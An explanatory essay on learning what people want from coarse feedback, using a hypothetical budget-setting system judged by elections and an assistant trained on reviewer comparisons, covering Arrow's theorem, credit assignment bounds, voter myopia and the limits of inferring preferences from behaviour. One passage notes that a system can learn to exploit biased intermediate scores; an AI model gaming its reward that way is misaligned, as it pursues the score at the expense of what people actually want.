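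Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data gives scores that match the data as closely as any scores can. If the three groups of reviewers were the same size, the model would give all the drafts equal scores and predict a 50–50 split for every pair, when the actual splits would be 67–33. More comparisons would only make the developers more certain of the wrong prediction.

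Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not specific to majority voting. If there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order, no method always turns their rankings into one consistent collective ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
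- No single voter's preferences always decide the outcome.

Majority voting on each pair meets the conditions but does not always give a consistent ranking, as the cycle shows. Borda's method always gives a consistent ranking (apart from ties) but violates the second condition. If the 25 reviewers who like z best moved it down to second place, x's average win rate would rise to 65% and overtake y's 55%, even though no reviewer had changed their preference between x and y.

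Cycles don't arise on every issue. If voters are choosing a level of fuel duty, and each prefers levels closer to her own favourite, majority preferences are always consistent. But cycles can arise when voters are dividing money. Suppose the budget country splits a fixed sum among three equally populated regions, and all citizens want as much as possible for their own region. Any division loses to another that takes money from one region and shares it between the other two. Even if the budget system had every citizen's ranking, a majority would vote to replace any division it chose.

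Arrow's theorem covers methods that use only rankings. Adding up people's utilities always gives a consistent ranking, because the totals are ordinary numbers. But Amartya Sen later showed that knowing how strongly each person feels is not enough to escape the theorem unless those strengths can be compared between people, which critics of adding utilities deny. Anyone who rejects such comparisons has to accept that some questions have no collective ranking for a system to learn.

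### Graded answers

Graded answers show how far opinions spread, and they can also capture some of the strength of preference that a yes or no leaves out. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) cites one earlier study in which training a system to the same standard took fewer questions with three-point feedback than with yes/no feedback, and another in which 11-point feedback led to higher rewards.

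Their own experiment concerns how to use graded answers once they are collected. They asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable people feel discussing politics at family gatherings. Each person answered every question on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers also converted the answers to five-point and yes/no scales. They then used a few people from one half of the group to predict the spread of answers in the other half.

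The simple method pulled the distribution of the few available answers towards a prior. The alternative was a model that learned from other questions how a few people's answers relate to everyone else's. With yes/no answers, the learned model had almost no advantage. With five-point answers, it needed about 44% fewer people to match the simple method, and with 11-point answers, it needed 54% fewer.

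Simple averaging ignores some of the information in graded answers. It estimates how many people would answer 3 or higher by counting how many in the sample did, so a 2 and a −5 count the same. But a sample full of 2s suggests that many other people would answer 3, unlike a sample full of −5s. A learned model can use that difference, which yes/no answers don't contain.

The evidence comes from one small group in one country, and the learned model needed the whole group's answers to many earlier questions. Kagrecha and colleagues also tested predictions of other people's answers, not their utilities. If one person marks 5 where another with the same feelings marks 3, a finer scale will not make their answers comparable.

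## One verdict on years of decisions

Even a vote that measured strength of preference perfectly would not identify which of the budget system's decisions citizens liked or disliked. Citizens vote after 48 monthly budgets, and their verdict covers all of them. If they reject the system, the reason may be a tax rise in month 3, a spending cut in month 40, or both. In machine learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions in a sequence deserve credit or blame for the final result. Outcome-level feedback gives a single score for the whole sequence, while step-by-step feedback gives a score for every decision.

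### Recovering monthly scores from totals

Suppose each month's budget is worth between 0 and 1 to citizens, and their verdict on a four-year term is the sum, a number from 0 to 48. The system has two kinds of budget, tight and generous. A term with 36 tight and 12 generous budgets scores 24, and a term with 12 tight and 36 generous ones scores 36. If a tight month is worth t and a generous month g, then

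36t + 12g = 24
12t + 36g = 36

The only solution is t = 0.375 and g = 0.875. This gives the system a value for each kind of month, although nobody scored individual months. It works because the two terms had different mixes of the two kinds of budget. If both had contained 24 budgets of each kind, both would have scored 30, and any two values adding up to 1.25 would have fitted.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) describes the general method. It counts how often the learner took each action in each situation in a sequence, then uses regression to find the scores whose predicted totals come closest to the observed ones. Noise makes this slower. If monthly scores vary at random and independently, a total over 48 months can have a standard deviation of up to 3.5. The estimated difference between generous and tight budgets, 0.5 in the example,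 then has a standard error of 0.2. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 33 terms, or 133 years.

Real budgets come in more than two kinds, and a generous budget in a boom may be worth less than the same budget in a recession. So the regression has to estimate a separate score for each pairing of situation and action. In the best guarantee Efroni and colleagues give, doubling the number of pairings quadruples the number of sequences needed.

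### What past terms have to cover

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcome-level feedback requires more data than learning from step-by-step feedback by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. Losing the monthly scores may therefore multiply the data required by some power of 48, but not by an exponential factor such as 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion). Their method uses half the past sequences to estimate the missing scores by regression, fills in those scores for the other half, and then runs any standard algorithm that expects a score at every step on the result.

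The regression's errors can cancel within a term. Suppose it overrates a generous March budget by 0.3 and underrates a generous April budget by 0.3. It still predicts the right total for every term that contains both, but it is off by 0.3 for any term that contains only one, so enough varied terms expose the mistake. The proof generalizes this idea. Many different histories lead to the same situation and many different futures follow it, and an error in the history can't cancel against all of those futures at once.

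The result therefore depends on what the past data cover. Suppose the system used to choose at random between two budgets every month, and now considers always choosing the first. Each month, the new plan is twice as likely to choose the first budget as the old system was, and the amount of data needed grows in proportion to this ratio. A sequence of 48 first choices would have turned up only once in 281 trillion terms, but Jia and colleagues show that the data need only contain each choice reasonably often in each situation where the new plan would make it, rather than whole sequences.

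A system that optimizes tends to violate even this condition, because it keeps repeating whatever it believes is best. If it has never cut school funding, the votes on its record can't show how citizens would react to a cut, however many votes there are. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that collect their own data. They find that the natural approach, which is to fit scores to the totals and then use those scores to guide exploration, can fail completely, because the learner may get stuck where nothing it tries reveals its mistake. Their method avoids this by estimating the scores and the long-run value of each action together, while judging untested actions optimistically. In the budget country, that would mean trying out budgets on citizens partly to see how they vote.

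### 230,000 terms

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the exact power of the horizon. If every step is worth between 0 and 1 and the learner may fall short of the best total by ε, then in the worst case it needs on the order of

H⁴/ε²

sequences, and that many are also enough, apart from logarithmic factors and the coverage ratio. With a score at every step, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε². Outcome-level feedback thus costs one extra factor of H.

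With 48 budgets per four-year term and a tolerated error of 10% of the maximum, ε is 4.8 and H⁴/ε² is about 230,000 terms, or 920,000 years. The step-by-step figure is 4,800 terms, and a century contains 25.

Both figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the requirement grows but aren't literal minimums. The constant in Ren and Xie's proof is so small that, at these values, the proof establishes a minimum of less than one term. But their hard case is simple enough to calculate directly. Every month the system chooses between two budgets without knowing which is better, and the term ends in a yes or a no. The chance of a yes is the term's total divided by 48, and nothing else is uncertain.

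Suppose the better budget is worth 0.72 and the worse one 0.28. One month's choice then changes the chance of a yes by 0.9 percentage points. If the system chooses at random for many terms, it can compare, for each month, how often each choice ended in a yes. After 6,700 terms, that comparison has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. The system would still pick the worse budget in about 23% of months, leaving it 4.8 points short of the best total. This is roughly the worst case for the method, because a bigger difference between the budgets would be easier to detect, and mistakes would matter less if the difference were smaller. The 6,700 terms would take 27,000 years, which is far less than 920,000 but still much too long to be practical.

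The assistant's developers face the same credit assignment problem, because a language model picks words one at a time but reviewers judge only finished drafts. For comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, Ren and Xie's guarantee grows with the horizon in the same way, with additional constants. By the same rough formula, the assistant's 7.3 million comparisons in four years would be enough for drafts of about 270 decisions.

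### When the verdict is not a sum

Citizens may not judge a term by simply adding up its months. They may give more weight to the last year, which a regression can account for by estimating a separate value for each month. Learning is harder if they vote yes only when all 48 monthly budgets were right. If the system had chosen at random between two budgets each month, only one term in 281 trillion would end in a yes. Each no would rule out one sequence of budgets without showing which budgets were wrong. Ren and Xie prove that any method may then need on the order of 2^H sequences, where H is the number of months. For H = 48, their bound requires at least 70 trillion terms to get within one-eighth of certain success.

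That bound assumes a system that starts by choosing at random. A system that already got each month right 99% of the time would win 62% of its votes even from this electorate. It would have far less to learn, though a no vote still wouldn't show which month it got wrong.

This kind of trouble can arise in just two steps. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the number of sequences needed grows exponentially with d, the number of features that determine the scores. With a score for each step, the same problem takes on the order of d²/ε² sequences. They show that the version with only total scores is as hard as a known search problem in which the reward stays flat until a guess comes close to a hidden direction, then rises.

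Adding two informative scores can produce a flat total. For example, let x measure how closely a tax reform matches citizens' preferences, from −1 to 1. Suppose the reform itself pleases them in proportion to x, and the spending cuts that pay for it displease them by the same amount, until x reaches 0.5 and the displeasure stops growing. Either score alone would reveal x. Their sum is the same for every reform with x below 0.5, so a vote on the two together doesn't show whether a reform was nearly right or completely wrong. If preferences have ten dimensions, x exceeds 0.5 for 6% of random reforms. With 100 dimensions, it does so for about one in 20 million.

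### Assumptions that shrink the figure

The 6,700 terms are for 48 unrelated choices. Preferences in one month usually have something to do with preferences in another, and a system that can assume this has fewer things to learn. Suppose the 48 months divide equally among a smaller number of yes/no preferences, each of which settles the right choice in all of its months. The calculation for the hard case then gives:

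| Separate preferences to learn | Terms for a 10% error | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6,700 | 27,000 |
| 12 | 420 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 26 | 104 |

The system could learn about three such preferences from a century of votes. It needs fewer votes to learn a consistent preference, because one that applies in 16 months changes the chance of a yes 16 times as much as one that applies in a single month. This advantage depends on how well the assumption holds that the same preference applies in all those months.

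A system can learn from yes/no verdicts even when they don't depend on a sum of monthly scores. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) assume only that the chance of success is a logistic function of some weighted features of the whole sequence. For the budget system, a feature could be the total rise in taxes over the term. They prove that a learner can approach the best possible success rate, but the number of sequences their guarantee requires grows with about the seventh power of the number of features, so doubling the features could multiply the sequences required by about 128. This is an upper bound, and better methods may need fewer.

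A more precise verdict would also help, because the winner's name is a very noisy measure of a term's total. If the vote share measured that total with a standard error of 4.8 points, learning all 48 choices would take a little over 300 terms.

Parallel jurisdictions could supply more terms in the same number of years. If 300 towns each ran their own budgets and held their own votes, a century would provide 7,500 terms. The country's 20,000 precincts wouldn't add terms in this way, because their voters all judge the same 48 national budgets. A recession would hit many towns at once, but comparing towns within the same term would remove whatever effect they shared. The system would also have to assume that people in different towns want the same things, or learn how they differ. Prior knowledge reduces the number of terms needed, because the system has to learn from the votes only what it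 doesn't already know.

### Late rewards and rare rewards

*Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, November 2026) seems to suggest that late feedback is a minor problem. In the paper, an agent makes a series of moves to catch a target and receives most of its reward at the end. Rewards can be sparse over time, because they come only after many moves, or sparse over outcomes, because only endpoints very near the target earn anything.

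Sparsity over outcomes slowed learning much more. If the agent's starting aim is off by six widths of the rewarded zone instead of four, learning takes nearly 9,000 times as long. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent must hit the target. Adding more moves before the reward has no such effect. The agent first learns to reach the target and then, in a comparatively short second phase, learns to take an efficient route.

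But the model assumes so many episodes that random variation averages out completely. It measures how fast an agent improves when every update points in the right direction on average, whereas the budget system can't determine the right direction from 25 verdicts. The result therefore doesn't contradict the H⁴/ε² bound, which counts episodes.

It does help explain why an electorate that rewards only a single sequence of budgets is so much harder to learn from than one that adds up the months, even though both vote after 48 budgets. Vastola and Rajan also find a partial remedy. If the agent varies its moves more widely while it is far from the target, learning time grows only with the cube of the distance, though budgets that varied that widely would be hard on the people living under them.

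### Preferences that move between votes

All these calculations assume that the right answers stay the same while the system learns them, but over a century they would change. Almost all the original voters would have died, and the survivors would have changed their minds about some things.

Suppose each vote gives a reading of one preference, with as much noise as signal. If the preference never changed, one vote would supply 0.5 bits about it, and 25 votes would supply 2.35. Now suppose the preference drifts, with a correlation of 0.8 between its values at successive votes. Older votes describe a preference that people no longer hold. Even an endless series of votes would supply only 0.71 bits about the current value, less than two votes would supply about a fixed preference.

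Changing circumstances cause a similar problem. A system could record whether each budget came during a recession, a war or a boom, and estimate separate scores for actions in each situation. But it would then have more combinations of situation and action to score, and no past data on new situations.

Voting more often would reduce both problems. With a vote every year, the horizon falls to 12. For the same 10% error, H⁴/ε² drops from about 230,000 four-year terms to 14,400 one-year terms, which makes learning 64 times faster in calendar time. The time calculated for the hard case drops from 27,000 years to about 420. But citizens would then judge many budgets before they had felt the effects, so their verdicts would be less useful for decisions that take years to pay off.

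### Approval ratings as monthly scores

At Gallup's pace, pollsters would publish about 130 approval ratings between votes, nearly three for every budget. If each rating scored the latest budget, the system would have feedback on each one and would no longer need to divide one verdict among 48 months.

Researchers have had some success with similar substitutes in machine learning. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) presents a method that turns a final success or failure into intermediate rewards for making progress, which cut the training time for some robot-control models roughly in half. The method needs no further human input, so it makes better use of the verdicts without adding information about what people want. Approval ratings do add information, because they record new answers from people. But *VeriGate* (2026) describes how learned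 scores of intermediate steps can be biased and how a system can learn to exploit them, and approval ratings carry the same risk. A final check on the result is harder to exploit, provided the check is trustworthy.

An approval rating reflects everything people remember about the system, not just the latest budget. The change since the previous month is closer to a monthly score, but it is noisy. With 1,000 respondents per poll, the difference between two ratings has a standard error of 2.1 points. If a certain kind of budget shifts approval by half a point, the system would need about 70 comparable months to estimate that shift with a standard error of a quarter of a point.

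Using changes in approval has another advantage. The changes over a term add up to final approval minus initial approval, so a system that maximizes their sum is maximizing approval on polling day. A system that maximized the sum of the ratings themselves could score well with a giveaway that kept approval ten points higher for 40 months, even if approval then collapsed before the vote.

Asking people for their opinions more often can also change their answers. Efroni and colleagues give the example of people testing a website, who may grow impatient and judge it more harshly the more often they are asked. Pollsters can limit this by contacting different people each time.

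Delay is harder to fix. If a budget takes a year to affect people's lives, the system credits the resulting change in approval to the wrong budget. The ratings can help most with decisions that people notice within weeks, such as a rise in fuel duty. A programme to train more teachers might cost money throughout the term and produce its first teachers after the vote, so every rating until then would count against it.

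## Causes of votes other than policy preferences

Citizens may want a teacher-training programme even if it loses votes before it produces any teachers. The budget system can only learn this from votes if it has a model of how preferences become votes, covering what people notice, whom they credit, how far back they look and who turns out. Political scientists have repeatedly tested the simplest model, in which people vote for whatever best serves their preferences, and found that it often fails.

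### Disaster relief and preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined how US voters responded to federal spending on disaster relief and on disaster preparedness, such as flood control. It combined results from more than 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on spending and disaster damage in the three years before each election. The regressions compared each county with itself over time and controlled for national swings and the county's previous vote.

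Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's vote share in a county by about 0.8 percentage points. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet a dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

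If the budget system assumed that citizens reward whatever they value, it would infer from these results that they place no value on preparedness, and would move the $195 million to relief. That would win about 7,200 votes nationwide and cause $2.9 billion of later damage, by Healy and Malhotra's estimates. Few citizens would accept that exchange if offered it directly.

Counties did not receive money at random, which is a usual weakness of studies of past elections. For example, presidents sent more relief to counties that had supported them. Healy and Malhotra controlled for past support, and the contrast between the two kinds of spending remained in their other checks. They also found that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Voters did not reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term either,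 so the pattern probably isn't due only to voters crediting the wrong president.

### Why preparedness might win no votes

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* to inferring preferences from electoral rewards at all. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. They also described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending did.

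They suggest that real voters seldom hear about prevention, whereas relief arrives when a disaster is in the news. The survey described exactly what each governor had done, which removed that obstacle, but its hypothetical votes had no real consequences. To check real behaviour, Gilens and colleagues found 11 referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put on general election ballots. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislatures' referendums on all subjects. One more defeat would have lowered the 82% to 73%, so the comparison shows only that preparedness was not unusually unpopular.

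Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, tested whether people underestimate what disaster preparedness achieves. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People who got no further information gave preparedness $44 million on average. Those who first read that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave it about $5 million more. Misperceptions therefore seem to explain some of the reluctance to fund it, though one striking example raised the average only a little. Even the group without this information wanted a far larger share for preparedness than the government spends, which suggests they don't consider it worthless.

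Voters may also have good reasons to punish spending they would benefit from. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) present a model in which politicians know more than voters about the need for prevention, and corrupt politicians can profit from it. In a simplified version, one politician in five is corrupt and the risk of flooding is high in one term in four. Honest politicians build flood defences only when the risk is high, and corrupt ones always build them. Half of the politicians who build are therefore corrupt, compared with a fifth of untested challengers, so a voter who can't judge the risk does better to replace anyone who builds.

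An honest politician who wants to stay in office therefore avoids building even when the risk is high. Voters know they are getting too little prevention, but they keep re-electing incumbents because a challenger would face the same incentive. In this model, voters punish prevention even though they want more of it and everyone reasons correctly.

Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, looked for such doubts in southern Malawi, where it floods almost every year. Participants repeatedly chose between two hypothetical parliamentary candidates, whose policies and results varied at random. They rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts, but valued successful preparedness about as much as successful relief. Hartmann concludes that people expect preparedness to fail. He found no evidence that they expect it to fail because of corruption, so the experiment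 supports the general idea that voters are uncertain, but not Gailmard and Patty's version of it.

The budget system could explain the American results in at least four ways:

| What citizens want | How they choose | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Relief, and hardly any preparedness | They reward what they want | Move money to relief |
| Both | They reward only spending they notice | Keep preparing, and publicize it |
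| Both | They doubt that preparedness works | Keep preparing, and demonstrate results |
| Both | They suspect officials who spend on it | Keep preparing, and let outsiders audit it |

All four fit the county results, and only the first would justify cutting preparedness.

### The election-year economy

A US president's party does well when the economy grows in the election year, and growth in earlier years seems to matter much less. *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (Lenz, 2014) describes research by Lenz and Andrew Healy on whether voters intend this. When asked, people said they gave all four years of a term about equal weight, and recent years slightly more. Healy and Lenz then ran more than two dozen studies, many of which showed participants graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term. Participants judged the term largely by the economy at the end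 of it.

Healy and Lenz attribute the extra weight voters give to the election-year economy to how governments and the media report economic statistics. Voters want to know total growth over the term, but the news mostly covers recent changes, so they substitute the recent figure without noticing. When the researchers showed participants total growth, the extra weight disappeared. This is unusually good evidence about preferences, because the stated intention agrees with the response to better information.

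Other studies find voters less short-sighted. Hellwig and Marinova (2016), in *When evaluating a president's economic performance, voters look across their entire record*, randomly assigned 1,044 Americans to answer questions about economic changes either over the past year or since President Obama took office. On unemployment, 60% of those asked about the whole period were right, compared with 47% of those asked about the past year. On growth, those asked about the past year did better, with 41% right compared with 28%. Voters seemed misinformed about both periods, and neither period consistently did more to explain how they planned to vote.

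*The Abiding Voter* (2020) used surveys that questioned the same Dutch voters several times between elections. Satisfaction with the government early in its term helped explain later votes, and a US replication found the same. But someone who likes the governing party may be satisfied early and vote for it later whatever it does, which weakens the evidence that people remember early performance.

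In data on 595 elections in 70 countries, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that governments gained votes when the average of their best year's growth and the election year's growth was high, with the best year counting for more. A simple version of this rule, with equal weights, can select a different government from the other two:

| Growth in years 1 to 4 | Total growth | Election-year growth | Average of best and last year |
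|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 4%, 4%, 0% | **12.5%** | 0% | 2% |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 3% | 6.1% | **3%** | 3% |
| 1%, 6%, 1%, 2% | 10.3% | 2% | **4%** |

The regression described earlier, which estimates a separate value for each month of a term, would measure the weights that voters apply. If Healy and Lenz are right, voters want to apply different weights, so even perfect estimates would lead the budget system to overvalue growth in the last year.

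Ignoring a government's older years could make sense if its competence changes, because its latest year is then the best guide to its next term. Achen (2012) accepts that standard models can justify short-sightedness in this way, but finds that the same models predict bizarre behaviour when made a little more realistic. This defence of voters also conflicts with what Healy and Lenz's participants said they were trying to do.

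### Shark attacks and other accidents

In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election that November. Achen and Bartels, in *Blind Retrospection*, argue that voters on the shore punished him for the attacks, as voters regularly punish governments for droughts and floods. Spalding (2026), in *Did Deadly Shark Attacks Influence The 1916 Presidential Election?*, quotes an original estimate that he lost about ten points. If events that no policy could have prevented move votes that much, a system learning from votes might infer that citizens disliked policies that had nothing to do with the result.

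Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, matched every fatal shark attack in US history with county returns from 1872 to 2012 and found no systematic effect. The result for New Jersey's beach counties shrank when they made other reasonable analytical choices, as did the result for beach towns when they corrected errors involving changes in town borders. They also ran the same analysis on elections without attacks to see how often it would produce an apparent effect by chance.

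Achen and Bartels reported a p-value of about 0.01, meaning an estimate as large as theirs would arise about one time in 100 if sharks had no effect. According to Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?*, a more appropriate figure is 0.32, or about one time in three. Coastal counties often swing together for local reasons, so treating them as independent makes chance patterns look significant.

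Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks generally sway presidential elections, so the national data had no bearing on their argument. That is a fair answer to the national analysis but not to the one-in-three result. The New Jersey evidence is too weak to establish an effect, although it can't rule out a modest one. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) notes that the attacks damaged tourism, so they did matter to some people. A hotel owner who had lost her summer's income might reasonably have asked what the government had done to help.

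Even firm evidence that events outside a government's control affect votes would not prove that voters are irrational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that such events give voters new chances to learn about the government. Suppose 60% of incumbents are competent, compared with 50% of challengers, and that flood defences hold 90% of the time under competent governments and 30% of the time under others. Without a flood, voters keep the incumbent. If a flood comes and the defences fail, the chance that the incumbent is competent falls to 18%, and voters replace her. This would happen to 34% of incumbents who face a flood, even if no voter blames them for the flood itself. A system that expected votes to reflect only policy preferences would misread these votes, which contain information about competence.

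### Party loyalty and turnout

Most votes hardly respond to these events. In Healy and Malhotra's data, a county that had given the president's party ten points more than another at one election typically gave it about nine points more at the next. Some of this loyalty must reflect settled views about policy, but some may come from family, religion or dislike of the other party, and the vote totals are the same either way.

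Party loyalty hides voters' reactions to particular policies. Suppose 90 of 100 voters always vote by party and split evenly, while the other ten respond to what the government does and split evenly at the last election. The government then raises a tax that 70% of each group dislikes. At the next election, seven of the ten responsive voters vote against the government, and its share falls from 50% to 48%. If the budget system treated every vote as a response to the tax, it would estimate opposition at 52% instead of 70%.

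Changes in turnout can move the result when nobody has changed their mind. If half the citizens support the budget system and 60% of each side votes, it gets 50% of the vote. If turnout among its opponents rises to 70%, it gets 46%. The margin moves by nearly eight points, more than the US popular vote typically moves between presidential elections. The opponents may have turned out in greater numbers because they felt more strongly, which would be worth knowing, or because their party ran a better campaign. Individual turnout records could show that the electorate had changed, but not why.

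### Approval and the economy

Party loyalty affects approval ratings even though turnout does not, and a system that predicted the ratings from their past relationship with the economy would now make large errors. US unemployment averaged 4.2% in 1999, when President Clinton's approval rating in Gallup polls was around 60%. Unemployment averaged 3.7% in 2019, but President Trump's approval rating was around 42%. In 2023, unemployment was 3.6% and President Biden's approval rating was around 40%.

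Earlier high inflation may explain Biden's ratings, but inflation was low in 2019, so that year is better evidence of a weaker link between the economy and presidential approval. During Trump's third year in office, an average of 89% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats approved of him. When each party's supporters are nearly unanimous, good economic news can change few people's minds. Three presidents are a small sample, though, and they differed in much besides the economy.

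Bad economic news may still matter, and the rise in fuel prices may have contributed to Trump's low approval rating in November 2026. The link may have weakened even though people care about prosperity as much as before, because they disagree more about who deserves credit for it or trust their own party's account of how the economy is doing.

Smaller swings also make each poll less informative, because sampling error stays the same size. If approval varies with a standard deviation of three points instead of ten, the first poll of 1,000 people provides about 1.2 bits of information on the level of approval instead of 2.8.

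### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

More votes would help the budget system measure all these patterns, but not identify which ones express what citizens want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general result about this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

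Their theorem states that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The proof is short: whatever a person does, one can imagine a planner that produces exactly that behaviour and ignores the reward altogether. Two explanations of a vote for higher fuel duty show the problem in a less extreme form:

- She wants a higher duty, and votes for the option she prefers.
- She wants a lower duty, and votes for the option she likes less.

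A voter who chooses what they prefer votes the same way in every referendum as a voter with the opposite preferences who chooses what they don't prefer. The earlier section on geometry showed how to recover the average preference from questions in every direction, but that method assumes voters choose what they prefer. Asking more questions could not confirm this assumption, because both kinds of voter would give the same answers.

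When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and reversing both parts of an explanation adds only a few instructions. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, such as that people want nothing and just behave as they do. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one.

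The weak assumption that people usually try to get what they want rules out the implausible explanation that voters choose what they like less. It does not distinguish among the four explanations of the disaster results, because people are trying to get what they want in all of them. A stronger assumption, that voters know what governments do and reward it accordingly, leaves only the explanation that the surveys contradict. The theorem matters in practice because the disputed explanations are all plausible.

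### Assumptions and data that would help

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions normative. These are assumptions about what people want or how they choose, and observation alone can't supply them. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Healy and Lenz's experiment relies on the plausible assumption that if a person changes her judgement after learning a relevant fact, the new judgement is closer to what she wants. Someone who denied this could say that the total-growth figure distracted participants from their real concern with the election year.

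Given that assumption, the most useful data come from changing what people know while leaving the policy alone. Suppose 300 towns have built flood defences, and an independent body publicizes the work in a randomly chosen half of them. The government should gain votes in those towns if citizens want preparedness but hadn't noticed it, while publicity should make little difference if they don't value it. If the change in the government's vote share has a standard deviation of five percentage points across towns, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so one election could reveal a two-point effect. The publicity would have to be accurate and plain, because flattering coverage might win votes regardless of whether citizens value preparedness.

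Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated systems that infer a reward function from a person's behaviour. When the person had a systematic bias and the system treated her mistakes as random, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. A system that modelled the bias correctly could learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person.

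In a vote on a park, each citizen would pay 10 in tax and get a benefit worth either 15 or 30, which the budget system considers equally likely. Rational citizens vote yes in both cases, so the system learns nothing from their votes. Citizens who weigh losses twice as heavily as gains vote yes only if the benefit exceeds 20. A system that knows about this bias learns the benefit from their vote, which gives it one bit of information. But if the benefit is 15 and they vote no, a system that assumes they are rational infers that the benefit is below 10 and cancels a park it would have built based on its prior alone.

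### Whether dense feedback avoids the problem

The assistant's reviewers face no recession or election campaign, and the developers know who answered each question, so the reviewers' comparisons avoid many of the problems that affect votes. The theorem still applies to these comparisons, because it assumes that the observer knows a person's behaviour in every possible situation. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to 7.3 million comparisons, or to 7.3 billion, would average out random errors but not a mistake that most reviewers share.

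If reviewers choose the longer of two drafts 60% of the time, they may want more detail, or they may be mistaking length for effort. A reward model trained on their choices rewards length equally in both cases. A reviewer who prefers a confident answer may want clarity or may not have noticed that the answer is wrong.

Dense feedback makes experiments much faster. Developers can write two drafts with the same content and different lengths, or mark the repeated sentences and ask reviewers again. They can attach a fact-check to half the confident answers and see whether reviewers still choose them. They could run thousands of such tests in a day, while the budget country would have to wait four years for each election. Developers would still have to assume that they should follow the better-informed choice.

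## How the threat of losing a vote constrains without teaching

Votes can also give a system a reason to respect preferences it already knows, even when citizens understand very little. A forum post, *Seemingly Irrational Voting*, imagines a voter who understands nothing about policy and doesn't know which experts to trust. She can still vote for the government only if she is better off than she was four years ago. If everyone votes this way, a government that wants to stay in office can't do better than try to improve the lives of a majority, though it has to know how to do that itself.

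### The threshold rule

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, models a politician who profits from public spending, for example through inflated contracts whose holders pay him back. Citizens all want the same, lower level of spending, and they re-elect him only if he keeps to a limit. He compares what he would give up now by obeying with what he would lose later by leaving office. In simplified form, he obeys if

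gain from cheating ≤ δ × value of staying in office

The discount factor δ is how much one unit of benefit next term is worth to the incumbent today. Suppose he gains 3 by cheating, and staying in office next term is worth 5 more to him than leaving. If δ is 0.7, being removed would lose him 3.5 in today's terms, so he obeys. If δ is 0.5, it would lose him 2.5, so he cheats and accepts defeat.

Longer terms weaken the threat because the punishment comes later. A yearly discount factor of 0.9 compounds to 0.66 over four years and 0.53 over six, so this politician would obey under four-year terms and cheat under six-year ones. Barro also finds that voters can benefit from paying politicians more than it takes to fill the post, since a better-paid politician has more to lose by being voted out.

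In Barro's model, voters judge what the politician does. In Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986), voters see only results, which also depend on luck. The politician learns how favourable conditions are, then decides how hard to work. The result is his effort multiplied by the conditions, and voters re-elect him if it reaches a bar they have set.

Suppose conditions are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and staying in office is worth 3.5 units of effort to the politician after discounting. If the bar is 1.75 and conditions are at 0.5, he needs 3.5 units of effort to pass, the most he is willing to make. In better conditions he does just enough to pass, and in worse ones he does nothing. He passes half the time, and the average result is 0.875. With a bar of 0.7 he would pass 80% of the time, and with a bar of 2.8 only 20%, but the average result would be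 0.56 in both cases. He learns nothing from the vote, because he knows beforehand whether he has passed.

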